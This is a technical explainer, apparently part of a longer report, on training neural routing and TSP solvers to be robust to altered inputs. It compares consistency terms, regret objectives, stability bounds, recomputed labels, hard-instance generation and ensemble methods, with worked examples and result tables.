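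The new method has no consistency term in the strict sense. It compares the network's prediction on the altered screen with a target computed from the true screen, and gives more weight to the worst errors. When Li, Zhang and colleagues weighted all errors equally, the RoadRunner score under attack fell from 48,230 to 36,760, below the earlier method's 44,960. On two other games, Freeway and BankHeist, the equally weighted version still did somewhat better than the earlier method. So a target computed from the true screen is not clearly better than a consistency term unless the worst errors also get more weight.

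Even when the best policy is the same with and without an attack, training may not find it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained four simulated robots directly against the strongest adversary. Returns under attack rose (from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper), but returns without an attack fell by 32% to 72%. They argue that the strongest adversary creates many extra points where the gradient vanishes, so training stops at a cautious policy that has low returns. They got better results by moderating the adversary during training.

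For a routing program that reads locations with some error, a consistency term is reasonable if all the true maps that could produce a given reading usually share a best tour. If they don't, a more direct option is to have the solver plan on the misread map during training, when the true map is also available, and measure the tour's length on the true map. The solver then learns which tour is shortest on average for a given reading.

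### When the plan comes before the facts

Suppose a motorway takes 20 to 60 minutes, depending on traffic, and a back road takes 30 to 35. A driver has to choose before knowing the traffic, so one answer must serve for every case. On the motorway, the driver may lose up to 30 minutes compared with the better choice. On the back road, the loss is at most 15. This loss is the regret of a route, and min-max regret chooses the route whose largest possible regret is smallest:

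$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{u}\left[c_u(\tau)-\min_{\tau'}c_u(\tau')\right]$$

Here c_u(τ) is the time that route τ takes under traffic u.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Robust Routing Problem with Uncertain Travel Times*, trained a neural solver to minimise this quantity. If each road's time can vary independently within a range, the worst traffic for a tour makes every road on the tour as slow as possible and every other road as fast as possible, so there is no need to search over all possible traffic. Slowing a road on the tour adds the full delay to the tour and at most the same delay to the best alternative. Speeding up any other road can only help the alternative.

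In their example with four stops, the roads on one tour take at most 5, 9, 4 and 4 minutes, or 22 in total. With the two unused roads at their fastest, the best tour takes 14 minutes. The first tour's largest regret is therefore 8 minutes.

They also state a version for traffic that can slow only a limited number of roads. It assumes the slow roads are the ones with the largest upper limits on travel time, which isn't always the worst case. If only one road can be slow, this assumption selects a road that always takes 10 minutes over one that takes between 1 and 9, even though only the second can add any delay. The error doesn't affect their travelling salesman experiments, where any number of roads can be slow.

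The solver receives the fastest and slowest time for every pair of stops and builds one tour. Training follows POMO but uses regret instead of tour length. A second network that already solves ordinary routing problems estimates the best alternative. On problems with 50 stops and times of up to 100 before scaling, the solver took 0.8 seconds and its regret was 1.99% above the best known value. Keeping the best of many attempts reduced the gap to 0.54% and took 46 seconds, while the best heuristic took about an hour.

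None of this needs a consistency term, because the solver receives the whole range of travel times as one input and so returns one tour for all of them. A consistency term might even train the model to return the wrong tour, since the plan for the original input isn't necessarily the right one to use in all cases. If the unaltered training input is a clear day, the term pulls the answer for every kind of traffic towards the motorway, which has the larger regret.

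### How much longer the old tour can be

Even when the solver sees a real change correctly, keeping the old tour may cost little, as in the four-city example. How little depends on how far the cities move. Suppose each of n cities moves by at most d:

1. Both ends of a road may move, so its length changes by at most 2d.
2. A tour has n roads, so the length of any fixed tour changes by at most 2nd.
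3. Let τ be the best tour on the old map and τ′ the best on the new one. On the new map, τ is at most 2nd longer than it was on the old map. There it was no longer than τ′.
4. Going back to the new map changes the length of τ′ by at most 2nd as well.

With c for lengths on the old map and c′ for lengths on the new one, this gives

$$c'(\tau)\ \le\ c(\tau)+2nd\ \le\ c(\tau')+2nd\ \le\ c'(\tau')+4nd$$

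The old tour is therefore at most 4nd longer than the new best tour. If only k cities move, the same steps give a bound of 4kd. If the solver's tour was g longer than the best tour on the old map, it is at most g + 4nd longer than the best tour on the new map.

To show how large that is, the table uses the random maps of 100 cities on which *Sym-NCO* (Kim, Park and Park, 2022) tested solvers. The best tour averages 7.76 in length on a square with sides of length 1. The table assumes that the new best tour has the same length, and scales the square up to a town 10 km across.

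| Each city moves by at most | All 100 cities move | One city moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10 m | 5.2% | 0.05% |
| 100 m | 52% | 0.5% |
| 1 km | 515% | 5.2% |

If one customer moves 200 metres, the old tour is at most about 1% longer than the best one, which is similar to the optimality gap of a neural solver that builds one tour per map. An error of one metre in every location hardly matters either. If all the customers move by 100 metres, the bound guarantees only that the old tour is at most 50% longer than the best one, which no dispatcher would accept. If they all move by about 1.1 km, the bound is useless in practice, because it allows as much extra length as a tour in random order would typically have.

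The bound also gets weaker as the number of cities, n, increases, because 4nd grows in proportion to n while the length of the best tour through random cities grows only with √n. With 10,000 cities, the best tour is about 72 times as long as the side of the square, so in the same town, moving every city 10 metres gives a bound of 56% instead of 5.2%.

The old tour usually does better than the bound, which assumes that every movement lengthens the old tour and shortens the new one. Even a small bound shows only that keeping the old tour does little harm, since a solver that finds the new best tour does at least as well. The bound applies only while the old tour is still allowed, and it doesn't help with changes as large as those of Zhou and colleagues.

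The KL divergence also doesn't account for tour length. If the probabilities change equally, it penalises a switch to a tour that is 20% shorter as much as a switch to one that is 0.2% shorter. A smoothness penalty makes more sense for a network that predicts the length of the best tour. Moving each of n cities by at most d changes that length by at most 2·n·d, so a penalty that starts only when two predictions differ by more than 2·n·d never penalises correct predictions.

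### When a stable plan is worth paying for

A dispatcher may prefer the old plan even if it's longer, because drivers know their rounds and customers expect a certain time. Kumabe and Yoshida (2022), in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, add that frequent changes can reduce users' trust and lead to unsafe decisions in fields such as medicine. In such cases stability is part of what makes an answer good, and algorithm researchers have studied how much quality is lost in achieving it.

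Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, measure how much an algorithm's output changes when someone removes a random link from a network. With E for the set of links, A(G) for the output on network G, and d_Ham for the number of links in only one of two outputs, the average sensitivity is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}d_{\text{Ham}}\big(A(G),\,A(G-e)\big)$$

This definition applies to algorithms that don't use randomness. They point out that an algorithm that always gives the same output has zero sensitivity but is useless. The measure is therefore informative only alongside a requirement on quality.

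An algorithm can sometimes be stable without giving a worse answer. In a network whose links have weights, a minimum spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the points with the lowest total weight. Kruskal's algorithm adds links from lowest to highest weight and skips any link between points that are already connected. Removing a link outside the tree leaves the tree unchanged, and removing one inside it means one other link replaces it. With 100 points and 1,000 links, the tree has 99 links, so about 90% of single-link removals don't change it. Prim's algorithm also finds a minimum spanning tree, but Varma and Yoshida showed that on some networks its output changes by an amount proportional to the total number of links. The difference comes from how the two algorithms choose among trees with the same total weight.

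In other problems no algorithm can be stable. For example, a driver on a ring road with 20 sections who wants to get to the opposite side can go either way round, using ten sections. Whichever way the algorithm chooses, even at random, half of all closures will block it and force the driver to replace all ten sections.

Sometimes an algorithm can be more stable only if it accepts a worse solution. A matching pairs up points that share a link, using each point at most once. On some networks, any algorithm that always finds the largest matching has an average sensitivity proportional to the number of points. Varma and Yoshida have an algorithm with an average sensitivity of at most 1, but it only guarantees a matching at least half the largest size.

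Kumabe and Yoshida study changes in travel times instead of missing roads. They call an algorithm Lipschitz continuous if the change in its output is at most a constant times the total change in its input, however small the input change is. For routes, they measure the change in output by the travel time on the roads that differ. No deterministic algorithm can meet this condition while also limiting how much longer its routes take than the shortest one. If two separate routes take almost equally long and one gradually gets slower, the algorithm must eventually switch, and at that point a tiny change in travel time replaces the whole route.

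Choosing the switching threshold at random makes a small change in traffic unlikely to change the route. Suppose two routes each take about 60 minutes. We draw a number u uniformly between −3 and 3 once, then always take route A when it is at most u minutes slower than route B. The chosen route is never more than 3 minutes slower than the other. If A gets slower by 0.1 minutes, the probability that the choice changes is at most 0.1/6, or about 1.7%. A switch removes 60 minutes of road and adds 60 different ones, so the expected change in the route is at most about 2 minutes, 20 times the change in traffic. If 6 extra minutes are acceptable, u can range from −6 to 6, and the factor falls to 10.

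It matters that u stays fixed. If the algorithm drew a new u every day, the route could change although the traffic hadn't. Kumabe and Yoshida call this shared randomness and give algorithms that are stable in this sense:

| Problem | Solution quality | Change in output per unit of change in input |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | at most 1 + ε times the best cost | about 1/ε |
| Shortest route | at most 1 + ε times the best length | about 1/ε, times at most (log n)³ |
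| Matching with the greatest weight | almost 1/8 of the best weight | about 1/ε |

In this table, ε is the allowed loss of quality, except for matching, where it is how far the result may fall below 1/8. For the first two problems, every algorithm provably has an instability of at least about 1/ε, so halving the allowed loss roughly doubles the minimum instability. *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Covering Problems* (2023) notes that such guarantees are usually harder to get than low average sensitivity, because they must hold for the worst change and for arbitrarily small changes. According to *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025), such algorithms now also exist for several covering problems, such as choosing points with the lowest total weight so that every link touches at least one of them.

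A consistency term is a crude way to get this kind of stability. It has no limit on how much longer the plan may become. It also compares plans for an input and an altered copy that the training program made up, while a dispatcher cares about changes from the plan that drivers are using now. It's more direct to give the solver the current plan τ₀ and charge a price μ for each road that changes:

$$\min_{\tau}\ c'(\tau)+\mu\,|\tau\,\triangle\,\tau_0|$$

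Suppose the current plan is 78.0 km long on today's map, and the shortest plan is 77.4 km and differs in eight roads. With a penalty of 0.1 km per changed road, the new plan totals 78.2 km, so the dispatcher keeps the current one. With a penalty of 0.05 km, it totals 77.8 km, so the dispatcher switches. The right answer now accounts for stability, and the penalty is how much extra distance it is worth to keep one road unchanged.

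### Rotated and mirrored maps

The case for a consistency term is strongest when a change to the input provably does not alter the right answer, such as rotating or mirroring a map. Kim and colleagues use such changes in Sym-NCO, a training method they add to existing neural solvers such as POMO.

One part of the method changes the average that POMO compares tours with. Suppose the solver finds tours of length 8.0 and 8.2 on a map, and 8.6 and 8.8 on a rotated copy. POMO would compare 8.6 with the rotated copy's average, 8.7, and count it as a good result. Kim and colleagues compare all four tours with their average, 8.4, so 8.6 counts as a poor result. In REINFORCE, changing the average mostly affects how noisy the updates are, not their average direction. So the benefit of this part probably comes from simply training on rotated maps, and from steadier updates.

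The other part is a real consistency term, but on the network's internal features instead of its output. Let h(x) be the features that the network computes for map x, Q a random rotation or reflection, and g a small extra network. The added loss is

$$-\cos\big(g(h(x)),\,g(h(Qx))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss is lowest when g produces similar outputs for both maps. Kim and colleagues also tried comparing h(x) and h(Qx) directly, and the tours got longer. They suggest that the network needs some freedom to represent the two maps differently. A consistency term can evidently make results worse even when both maps have exactly the same right answer.

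The table shows optimality gaps on unaltered problems with 100 cities or customers, except for the last row, which uses a public collection of realistic maps.

| Problem | POMO | Sym-NCO |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, one tour | 1.04% | 0.94% |
| Travelling salesman, best of 100 | 0.44% | 0.39% |
| Vehicle routing, one plan | 3.93% | 2.88% |
| Vehicle routing, best of 100 | 1.67% | 1.46% |
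| Maps from TSPLIB | 1.87% | 1.62% |

The improvements are modest, and smaller when the program keeps the best of many tours. Still, they contrast with TRADES, whose consistency term lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. Kim and colleagues didn't test against attacks, so the results don't show whether the solvers also became more robust.

Another option is a network that treats rotated maps alike by construction. Kim and colleagues replaced POMO's encoder with one such design, and it did much worse and failed to converge. One experiment with one design isn't strong evidence against the idea.

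### When the answer changes in a known way

Some alterations change the answer by a known rule. If the cities on a map are renumbered, the best tour is the same loop with new numbers. Doubling all the distances doubles the length of the best tour but doesn't change its route. If the solver returns compass directions, rotating the map must rotate them too.

A consistency term can handle these cases if the program transforms the original output before comparing. Write T for the known effect on the answer of an alteration a, f for the model, and D for a measure of difference:

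$$D\big(T f(x),\ f(a(x))\big)$$

Suppose a solver gives city B a probability of 0.7 as the next stop, C 0.2 and D 0.1. If we swap the names of B and D, the correct output becomes 0.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.7 for D. An ordinary consistency term penalizes that output by 1.17 before multiplying by β. The transformed version applies the same swap, T, to the original output before comparing the two, so its penalty is zero. The usual TRADES term is the special case in which T leaves the output unchanged.

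*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) develops this into a definition of robustness. The definition transforms inputs and outputs together and measures the distance between two inputs after aligning them as closely as possible. A map and its rotated copy then have a distance of zero, although every city may have moved a long way. If someone rotates a map and also shifts each city by a metre, only the shift counts as a perturbation. The alignment doesn't determine whether the answer should stay the same under that shift.

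Known changes aren't limited to symmetries. Geisler and colleagues' added cities, for which the new best tour is provably known, also fit the formula.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps lead from the kind of alteration to a training target:

1. Decide what the altered copy stands for. It may be a misreading of an unchanged world, one of several possible futures, or a real change that the model sees correctly.
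2. For a misreading, estimate how often true inputs with different right answers can produce the same reading. If this is rare, use a consistency term, or compare the output on the altered copy with the right answer for the true input. If it is common, let the model plan on the misread copy and score the plan on the true input.
3. If the plan has to come before the facts, give the model the whole range of possibilities as its input. Train it on regret, or on average cost if the probabilities are known.
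4. For a real change, look for a rule that turns the old answer into the new one. If there is one, apply it to the original output and penalise the remaining difference. If the rule leaves the answer unchanged, this is an ordinary consistency term.
5. If there is no such rule, leave the consistency term out and train on the new answer or on its cost. If changing plans is expensive, put a price on each change from the plan in use. For small movements, compare 4nd with the extra distance you can accept, because keeping the old tour may be good enough.
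6. If you do use a consistency term, train the same model with β = 0 as well. Score both on unaltered and altered inputs, using the true input's answer for misreadings and the new answer for real changes. Keep the term only if it improves the scores that matter for your use.

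## Train on recomputed answers or on cost

If a change to the input alters the right answer and no symmetry gives the new one, the training signal has to be computed from the altered input. The signal can be either the new right answer or the cost of the solution the solver returns.

The most obvious way to get the new answer is to solve the altered problem exactly, which is fast enough on small maps. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) timed Concorde, the standard exact solver for the travelling salesman problem. The hardest of 100,000 random 20-city maps took 0.08 seconds, and the median for maps of up to 300 cities in the public collection TSPLIB was 0.097 seconds. At 0.097 seconds per map, one processor core can solve 10,000 altered maps in about 16 minutes.

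An adversary can make this much slower. Fravel and colleagues used a search program to choose distances between 20 cities that would slow Concorde down. One instance it found took 8.0 seconds to solve, and 10,000 like it would take about 22 hours. The program could choose distances that no real map has, so ordinary maps are probably safer. But exact solving is still risky for training that deliberately looks for hard instances.

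### Changing a formula without changing its answer

Geisler and colleagues avoid most of this work with their sound perturbation models, in which the new answer follows from one already known.

One of their problems is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals, such as "a" or "not a". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes at least one literal in every clause true. There are three rules for altering a formula:

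- If the formula has a known solution, add or remove literals freely, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. The old solution then still works.
- If the formula has no solution, remove literals, but leave at least one in each clause. Any solution of the shorter formula would also have solved the original.
- If the formula has no solution, add clauses. A new clause can only rule out more choices. More generally, anything may change outside a group of clauses that already contradict each other.

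Suppose the formula is (a or b) and (not a or c), and the known solution makes a and c true and b false. We may delete b, because a still makes the first clause true. We may not delete c, because the known solution makes "not a" false. The formula without c would still have a solution, with a false and b true, but finding it takes a new search. The rules are therefore safe but exclude some changes that would leave the formula solvable.

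All three rules keep the yes-or-no answer the same, so a consistency term would be legitimate here. But since the right answer is known, training on it directly makes more sense and also corrects a network that was wrong about the original formula.

### Adding a city to a solved map

For the travelling salesman problem, the answer does change, but in a known way. Suppose we have the best tour of a map and add a city Z. Write w(A, B) for the distance between two cities. Visiting Z between A and B adds a detour of

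$$d(A,B)=w(A,Z)+w(B,Z)-w(A,B)$$

Let P and Q be neighbours in the old best tour. If d(P, Q) is smaller than the detour for every other pair of cities, including pairs that aren't neighbours, the new best tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any tour of the new map, and let A and B be the neighbours of Z in it.
2. Remove Z and join A to B. This leaves a tour of the old cities that is shorter by d(A, B). It can't be shorter than the old best tour.
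3. The new tour is therefore at least as long as the old best tour plus d(A, B), which is at least the old best tour plus d(P, Q). Inserting Z between P and Q gives exactly that length.

The four-city map from earlier has A at (−1, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 2) and D at (−0.01, 1). Its best tour is A, B, C, D and back to A, with a length of 6.643. If we add a fifth city, Z, at (0, −0.1), just below the road from A to B, visiting it between A and B adds 0.010, while visiting it between any other pair adds at least 0.684. A and B are neighbours in the original best tour, so the new best tour is A, Z, B, C, D and back to A, with a length of 6.653.

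If Z is instead at (−0.5, 1), it lies on the straight line from A to C. The smallest detour is then zero, for A and C, but they aren't neighbours in the old tour because D comes between them, so the condition fails. The shortest tour made by inserting Z into the old one has length 6.844, while the new best tour has length 6.657. In the new best tour, Z takes D's place between A and C, and D moves to the other side of the loop.

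Checking the condition is fast, because a map of 100 cities has 4,950 pairs and each needs one addition and one subtraction. After a successful insertion the new tour is also optimal, so a program can add another city the same way. However, the method needs an optimal tour to start from, and the condition doesn't cover moving or removing a city. It also excludes insertions that rearrange the rest of the tour, which may be the ones a solver most needs in its training data.

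### Attacks with known answers, and training on them

Geisler and colleagues use these alterations to look for instances that a particular neural solver gets wrong. For the travelling salesman problem, their attack adds cities so that the solver's route differs as much as possible from the new best tour. The attack uses the solver's gradients, so it works only on differentiable solvers such as neural networks. They argue that the usual tests overstate how well neural solvers perform, because most datasets contain only a simpler version of the problem and probably include spurious features. These are clues that happen to correlate with the right answer in a particular dataset.

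The same alterations can supply training data. The program attacks the current solver, works out the new answer by the rules above, and trains the solver on the altered instance with that answer as the label. This is ordinary adversarial training, except that the label changes when the right answer does.

Correct labels remove one source of damage, but they don't guarantee that the solver improves on every instance. Geisler and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness needn't conflict if the solver has enough capacity, which a real network may not have. The network may also adapt to the attacks used in training and get worse on other instances.

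### Scoring the tour on the altered map

If no rule gives the new answer, a solver can often learn from the cost of its solutions instead. POMO already trains this way, comparing tours with each other rather than with the optimal tour. When the map is altered, the program only has to measure the tours on the new map.

On the four-city map, after D moves from (−0.01, 1) to (0.01, 1), the old tour is 6.6574 long and the new best tour is 6.6433 long. If the solver produces each tour once, the average length is 6.6504. Each tour differs from it by 0.007, so the update makes the shorter new tour more likely and the old one less likely. If D moves from (−0.3, 1) to (0.3, 1) instead, the difference from the average is 0.21, and this factor in the update is about 30 times as large. The training signal is strongest where keeping the old tour adds the most length. A consistency term would push the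 solver towards the old tour in both cases.

Training on cost works for any problem where a program can quickly compute a proposed solution's cost, such as routing or scheduling. It doesn't fit a yes-or-no question like satisfiability, because a wrong "no" provides no solution to score. In routing, a tour's length alone doesn't show how far it is from the best tour. A long tour may be a poor solution to an easy map or an excellent solution to a spread-out one, so finding the maps that the solver handles badly requires another measure.

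### Making maps harder as the solver learns

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum*, a different group again from the one behind TRADES, estimate how hard a map is without solving it. They compare the solver M with a slightly improved copy M′, which they can make by training M for a few more steps. With c for the length of each solver's tour on map x, the hardness is

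$$H(x,M)=\frac{c_M(x)-c_{M'}(x)}{c_{M'}(x)}$$

If M finds a tour of length 8.4 and M′ finds one of length 8.0, the hardness is 5%. If the best tour, which nobody has computed, has length 7.8, the true optimality gap is 7.7%. The hardness can never exceed the true gap, because M′ can't find a tour shorter than the best one. But it can be far too low, because if both versions make the same mistake, the hardness is zero and the map looks easy.

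The attack moves the cities in the direction that increases H, with a step size η, and then rescales the map to fit the unit square. For a solver that chooses tours τ with probability p, the direction is

$$\nabla_x H=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{c(\tau,x)}{c_{M'}(x)}\,\nabla_x\log p(\tau\mid x)+\frac{\nabla_x c(\tau,x)}{c_{M'}(x)}\right]$$

The first term moves the cities so that the solver chooses long tours more often, and the second moves them so that the tours it chooses become longer. This formula treats the length of M′'s tour as fixed, although that tour also changes when the cities move. Part of the movement may therefore just lengthen every tour, including the best one. Rescaling removes uniform stretching but not all other changes that lengthen every tour.

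In practice, the attack raised a 50-city solver's gap from 1.70% on random maps to 12.36% on maps altered with η = 5. The best tours of the altered maps were shorter on average, 4.35 instead of 5.70, so longer best tours don't explain the larger gap. The gap was only 0.7% with η = 0.1 and 14.7% with η = 10.

During training, the program mixes random and altered maps and gives the harder ones more weight. In the simplest version, map i gets a weight proportional to exp(Hᵢ/T), where Hᵢ is its hardness and T is the temperature. For two maps with hardness 10% and 2%, T = 1 gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48, while T = 0.1 gives 0.69 and 0.31. In the paper's explanation, weight shifts to harder maps as T falls, but the pseudocode raises T during training, so anyone implementing this should check the direction of the schedule.

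Hardness has to be remeasured as the solver improves, since a map that was hard early in training may become easy. *DCL-GPGLS* (2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of solver for large vehicle routing problems. Its program evolves a population of search rules, re-estimates each instance's difficulty after every generation, and adjusts how often it uses that instance.

### Starting from more varied maps

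A gradient attack can only find hard maps near its starting points. Li, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, found that one step of hardness-adaptive training changes a coordinate by a median of only 0.023 on a 1-by-1 square. The maps therefore still look much like the uniformly random ones they came from. The trained solver's worst failures were on maps with large empty areas, where it sometimes returned tours that crossed themselves, an obvious mistake.

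TSPLib50 is a test set made by repeatedly drawing 50 cities from the maps in TSPLIB. Hardness-adaptive training reduced the average gap on it from 2.50% to 1.82%, and the gap on the worst 0.5% of maps from 33.2% to 13.4%, which is still large.

Li, Bae and colleagues then changed the starting maps. They designed a source of clustered maps and used it to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn random numbers into new examples. The maps it generates mix tight clusters with scattered cities, and the attack moves these cities as before. The table shows the gaps on the worst maps in TSPLib50, including results for versions of the method with one part removed.

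| Training maps | Worst 1% | Worst 0.5% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform maps, with gradient attack | 11.1% | 13.4% | 18.7% |
| Clustered maps, with gradient attack | 9.4% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| Generated maps, with gradient attack | 8.7% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Generated maps, no gradient attack | 9.2% | 10.1% | 12.2% |

Replacing uniform maps with clustered ones accounts for more than half of the improvement on the worst 1% and worst 0.5%, and the generator adds some more. Once the starting maps are varied, the gradient attack hardly matters. The result for the worst 0.1% is slightly better without it, but that group has only ten maps, so this difference may be chance. For someone starting out, adding clustered maps is the easiest thing to try.

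Varied maps made little difference on TSPLib50, where the full method's average gap was 1.83%, about the same as with hardness-adaptive training alone. The tests stopped at 50 cities, and the generator can only produce the kinds of maps its training source covers or nearly covers. *Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation* (2025) tries to improve coverage by using a language model to guide the generation of realistic problems, then adapts existing solvers to them. Across a wide range of problem sizes, it reports average gaps of 1.05% on TSPLIB and 2.71% on CVRPLib, a similar collection for vehicle routing.

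### Alterations that can't make the best solution worse

Another way to recognise a failure without solving the problem is to allow only changes that cannot raise the best cost. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this by removing constraints or reducing costs. For example, the attacker may remove the rule that one job must wait for another in a scheduling problem, or halve the length of a road in the travelling salesman problem.

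Suppose a solver returns a tour of length 22 when the shortest possible tour is 20. The attacker halves the length of a road that the solver's tour doesn't use, and the solver now returns a tour of length 23. The shortest tour is still at most 20, so the solver's excess has grown from 2 to at least 3. The test is therefore valid even though the shortest length is unknown.

The attacker searches for a sequence of such changes that raises the solver's cost as much as possible. It doesn't need gradients, so it works on hand-designed programs as well as neural networks. Lu and colleagues tested it on the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, where the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. The table shows how much longer the solvers' tours became after an attacker trained by reinforcement learning halved the lengths of some roads.

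| Solver | 20 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest unvisited city | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Repeatedly insert the furthest city | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| MatNet, a neural solver | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| LKH3, a hand-designed heuristic | 0.1% | 0.6% |

These rises understate the damage, because the best tours probably became shorter. When the attacker halved random roads on the 20-city problems, LKH3's tours became 2.7% shorter on average.

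Exact solvers can also fail this test if they have little time. When the commercial solver Gurobi had one second per instance to choose groups that cover valuable items, the attack reduced the value it covered by 24%, even though the best possible value couldn't have fallen. When Gurobi had no time limit, the attack made it take longer instead.

This test catches solvers that respond to a shortened road with a longer tour, but it misses solvers that should change their tour and don't. Halving a road never makes the old tour longer, so a solver that keeps its old tour always passes. Suppose the halved road creates a new best tour of length 15, but the solver still returns its old one of length 22. Its excess over the best tour has grown from 2 to 7, yet the attack counts as unsuccessful because the solver's tour didn't get longer.

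It also works only for problems with a suitable one-way change. On a map given by coordinates, one usually can't halve a single road, because moving a city also changes its distance to the others. The method is also a slow and indirect source of training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't use the current network's gradients, which makes it hard to fit into the inner step of adversarial training. Lu and colleagues leave training on their hard instances to future work.

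### Generators that learn what is hard

A network can learn to produce hard problems rather than alter existing ones. In *Learning to Generate Hard Instances*, Jiang, Wu and Zhang (2024) use reinforcement learning to train two networks in turn. One builds a vehicle routing problem piece by piece, and the other measures how hard that problem is for a given solver. During training, the measuring network gradually replaces the original solver. Jiang and colleagues report that this attack significantly worsens the results of both neural solvers and conventional heuristics, and that the replacement solver is more robust and performs better on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

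This design doesn't depend on starting maps the way a gradient attack does, but it needs a pretrained solver and two more networks. Those two networks affect what each other learns, so if the measuring network is poor, the generator learns to produce problems that look hard but aren't.

Liu and colleagues extended hard-instance training to problems with several objectives in 2026. For example, a delivery company may want to reduce both distance and cost, and no single plan may be best for both. A solver returns a set of plans, one for each way of weighting the objectives. Hypervolume is a score for the whole set. With two objectives, it is the area of outcomes that at least one plan matches or beats, up to a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 for both, a plan with a distance of 4 and a cost of 8 covers an area of 12. Adding a plan with a distance of 7 and a cost of 5 raises the total to 21.

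The attack creates separate hard instances for each weighting of the objectives. For problems with two objectives, it uses 101 weightings and 100 ordinary instances for each, which gives 10,100 hard instances. It modifies each instance with three gradient steps that increase the weighted cost, because three had the largest effect in tests with one to ten steps. On problems with 100 items or customers, the attack produced hypervolume gaps relative to conventional methods of up to 7.09% for a packing problem and 4.32% for vehicle routing. The conventional methods' hypervolume also fell, so the gap is a better sign of solver failure than the hypervolume itself.

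For each batch drawn from its mixture of ordinary and hard instances, the defence also tries several slightly different weightings and trains on the one with the worst weighted cost. The table shows hypervolume gaps before and after this training, for two solvers on clustered test problems of size 100. A negative gap means the solver beat the conventional method, which is possible because that method isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

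| Problem | PMOCO | CNH |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, two objectives | 1.40% → 0.06% | 0.85% → −0.09% |
| Travelling salesman, three objectives | 3.07% → 0.96% | 2.13% → 0.80% |
| Vehicle routing, two objectives | 2.75% → −0.31% | 1.67% → −2.01% |
| Packing, two objectives | 1.91% → 1.04% | 1.47% → 0.60% |

The defence also improved results on ordinary, larger problems. On travelling salesman problems with 150 cities and two objectives, it reduced CNH's gap from 1.48% to 0.63%. But the defended solvers trained for 200 more rounds than the originals, so this result doesn't show that the defence avoids the usual trade-off. A fair test would give the originals the same extra training on ordinary instances. The program also creates the hard instances only once, using the original solver, so they may become easy as the solver improves, before training ends.

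An instance can also be hard only for the solver used in the search. Fravel and colleagues searched for factory scheduling problems that one exact solver was slow to solve. The one they found took that solver 18.2 seconds, but another solver needed only 0.33 seconds. Difficulty can even depend on a solver's random seeds. One of their 20-city problems took the solver Concorde 9.97 seconds with the seeds used in the search and 1.31 seconds with new ones. An improvement on hard instances from one generator may therefore mean only that the solver has learned to handle that generator's instances. A separate test set of real problems, or of hard instances found by attacking a different solver, can help check for this if it is kept out of training.

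## Recover clean performance with several models

Training on tour length gives a solver a correct training signal on an altered map, but it can still make the solver worse on ordinary maps. Zhou and colleagues measured this decline in POMO on maps of 100 cities. They used no consistency term, so the trade-off they found must have another cause.

Their attack made POMO's tours 35.803% longer than the best ones on average. Adversarial training cut that gap to 0.330% but raised the gap on unaltered maps from 0.144% to 0.365%.

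In a town 10 km across, the best tour through 100 random customers is about 78 km long, and the loss adds only about 170 metres. We can reuse the break-even calculation from the sweep over β. If a share q of the maps are like the attacked ones, adversarial training lowers the average gap when q is above 0.221/(0.221 + 35.473), or about 0.6%. A dispatcher who expects more than one such map in 160 should accept the loss.

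After adversarial training, the gap was slightly smaller on attacked maps than on unaltered ones. This can happen in routing because the attacked map replaces the original. On photographs, robust error can't be lower than clean error.

### Three copies that train together

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is the Collaborative Neural Framework, which trains several copies of a solver and divides the training maps among them. It works as follows:

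1. Make three copies of a POMO solver that has already been trained on ordinary maps.
2. Draw a batch of unaltered maps and attack each copy separately, so that every map yields one altered version per copy.
3. Make one more altered version by attacking whichever copy currently finds the shortest tour on that map. Check which copy is best again after each step of the attack.
4. Run all three copies on all the maps, including the unaltered ones. Give the maps and the tour lengths to a router, a small extra network that scores how useful each map would be for training each copy.
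5. Train each copy on the maps with the highest scores for it, using POMO's usual reinforcement learning.
6. Measure how much the shortest of the three tours has improved, and train the router to repeat the choices that helped.
7. When training is over, discard the router. Run all three copies on each new map and keep the shortest tour.

Step 3 is needed because a map that fools only one copy does little harm. Suppose the three copies find tours of length 8.0, 8.6 and 8.9. The program returns the tour of length 8.0, so making the third copy's tour even longer changes nothing. An attacker has to make the best copy fail. With c_j(x) for the length of copy j's tour on map x, and ℓ for the attacker's loss, each step is

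$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\nabla_x\ell(x^t;\theta_b)\right),\qquad b=\arg\min_j c_j(x^t)$$

The projection Π rescales the map to fit the unit square. If the attack succeeds against copy b, another copy may become the best, and the attack then targets that copy in the next step.

The copies start out identical and become different because they train on different maps. In step 5, each copy receives the same number of maps. If each map went to its best-scoring copy instead, one copy could get nearly all of them and the other two would learn little.

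### What the framework gains and costs

The table shows the optimality gaps on 100-city maps.

| Training | Models | Gap on unaltered maps | Gap on attacked maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 1 | 0.144% | 35.803% |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 0.365% | 0.330% |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 0.255% | 0.243% |
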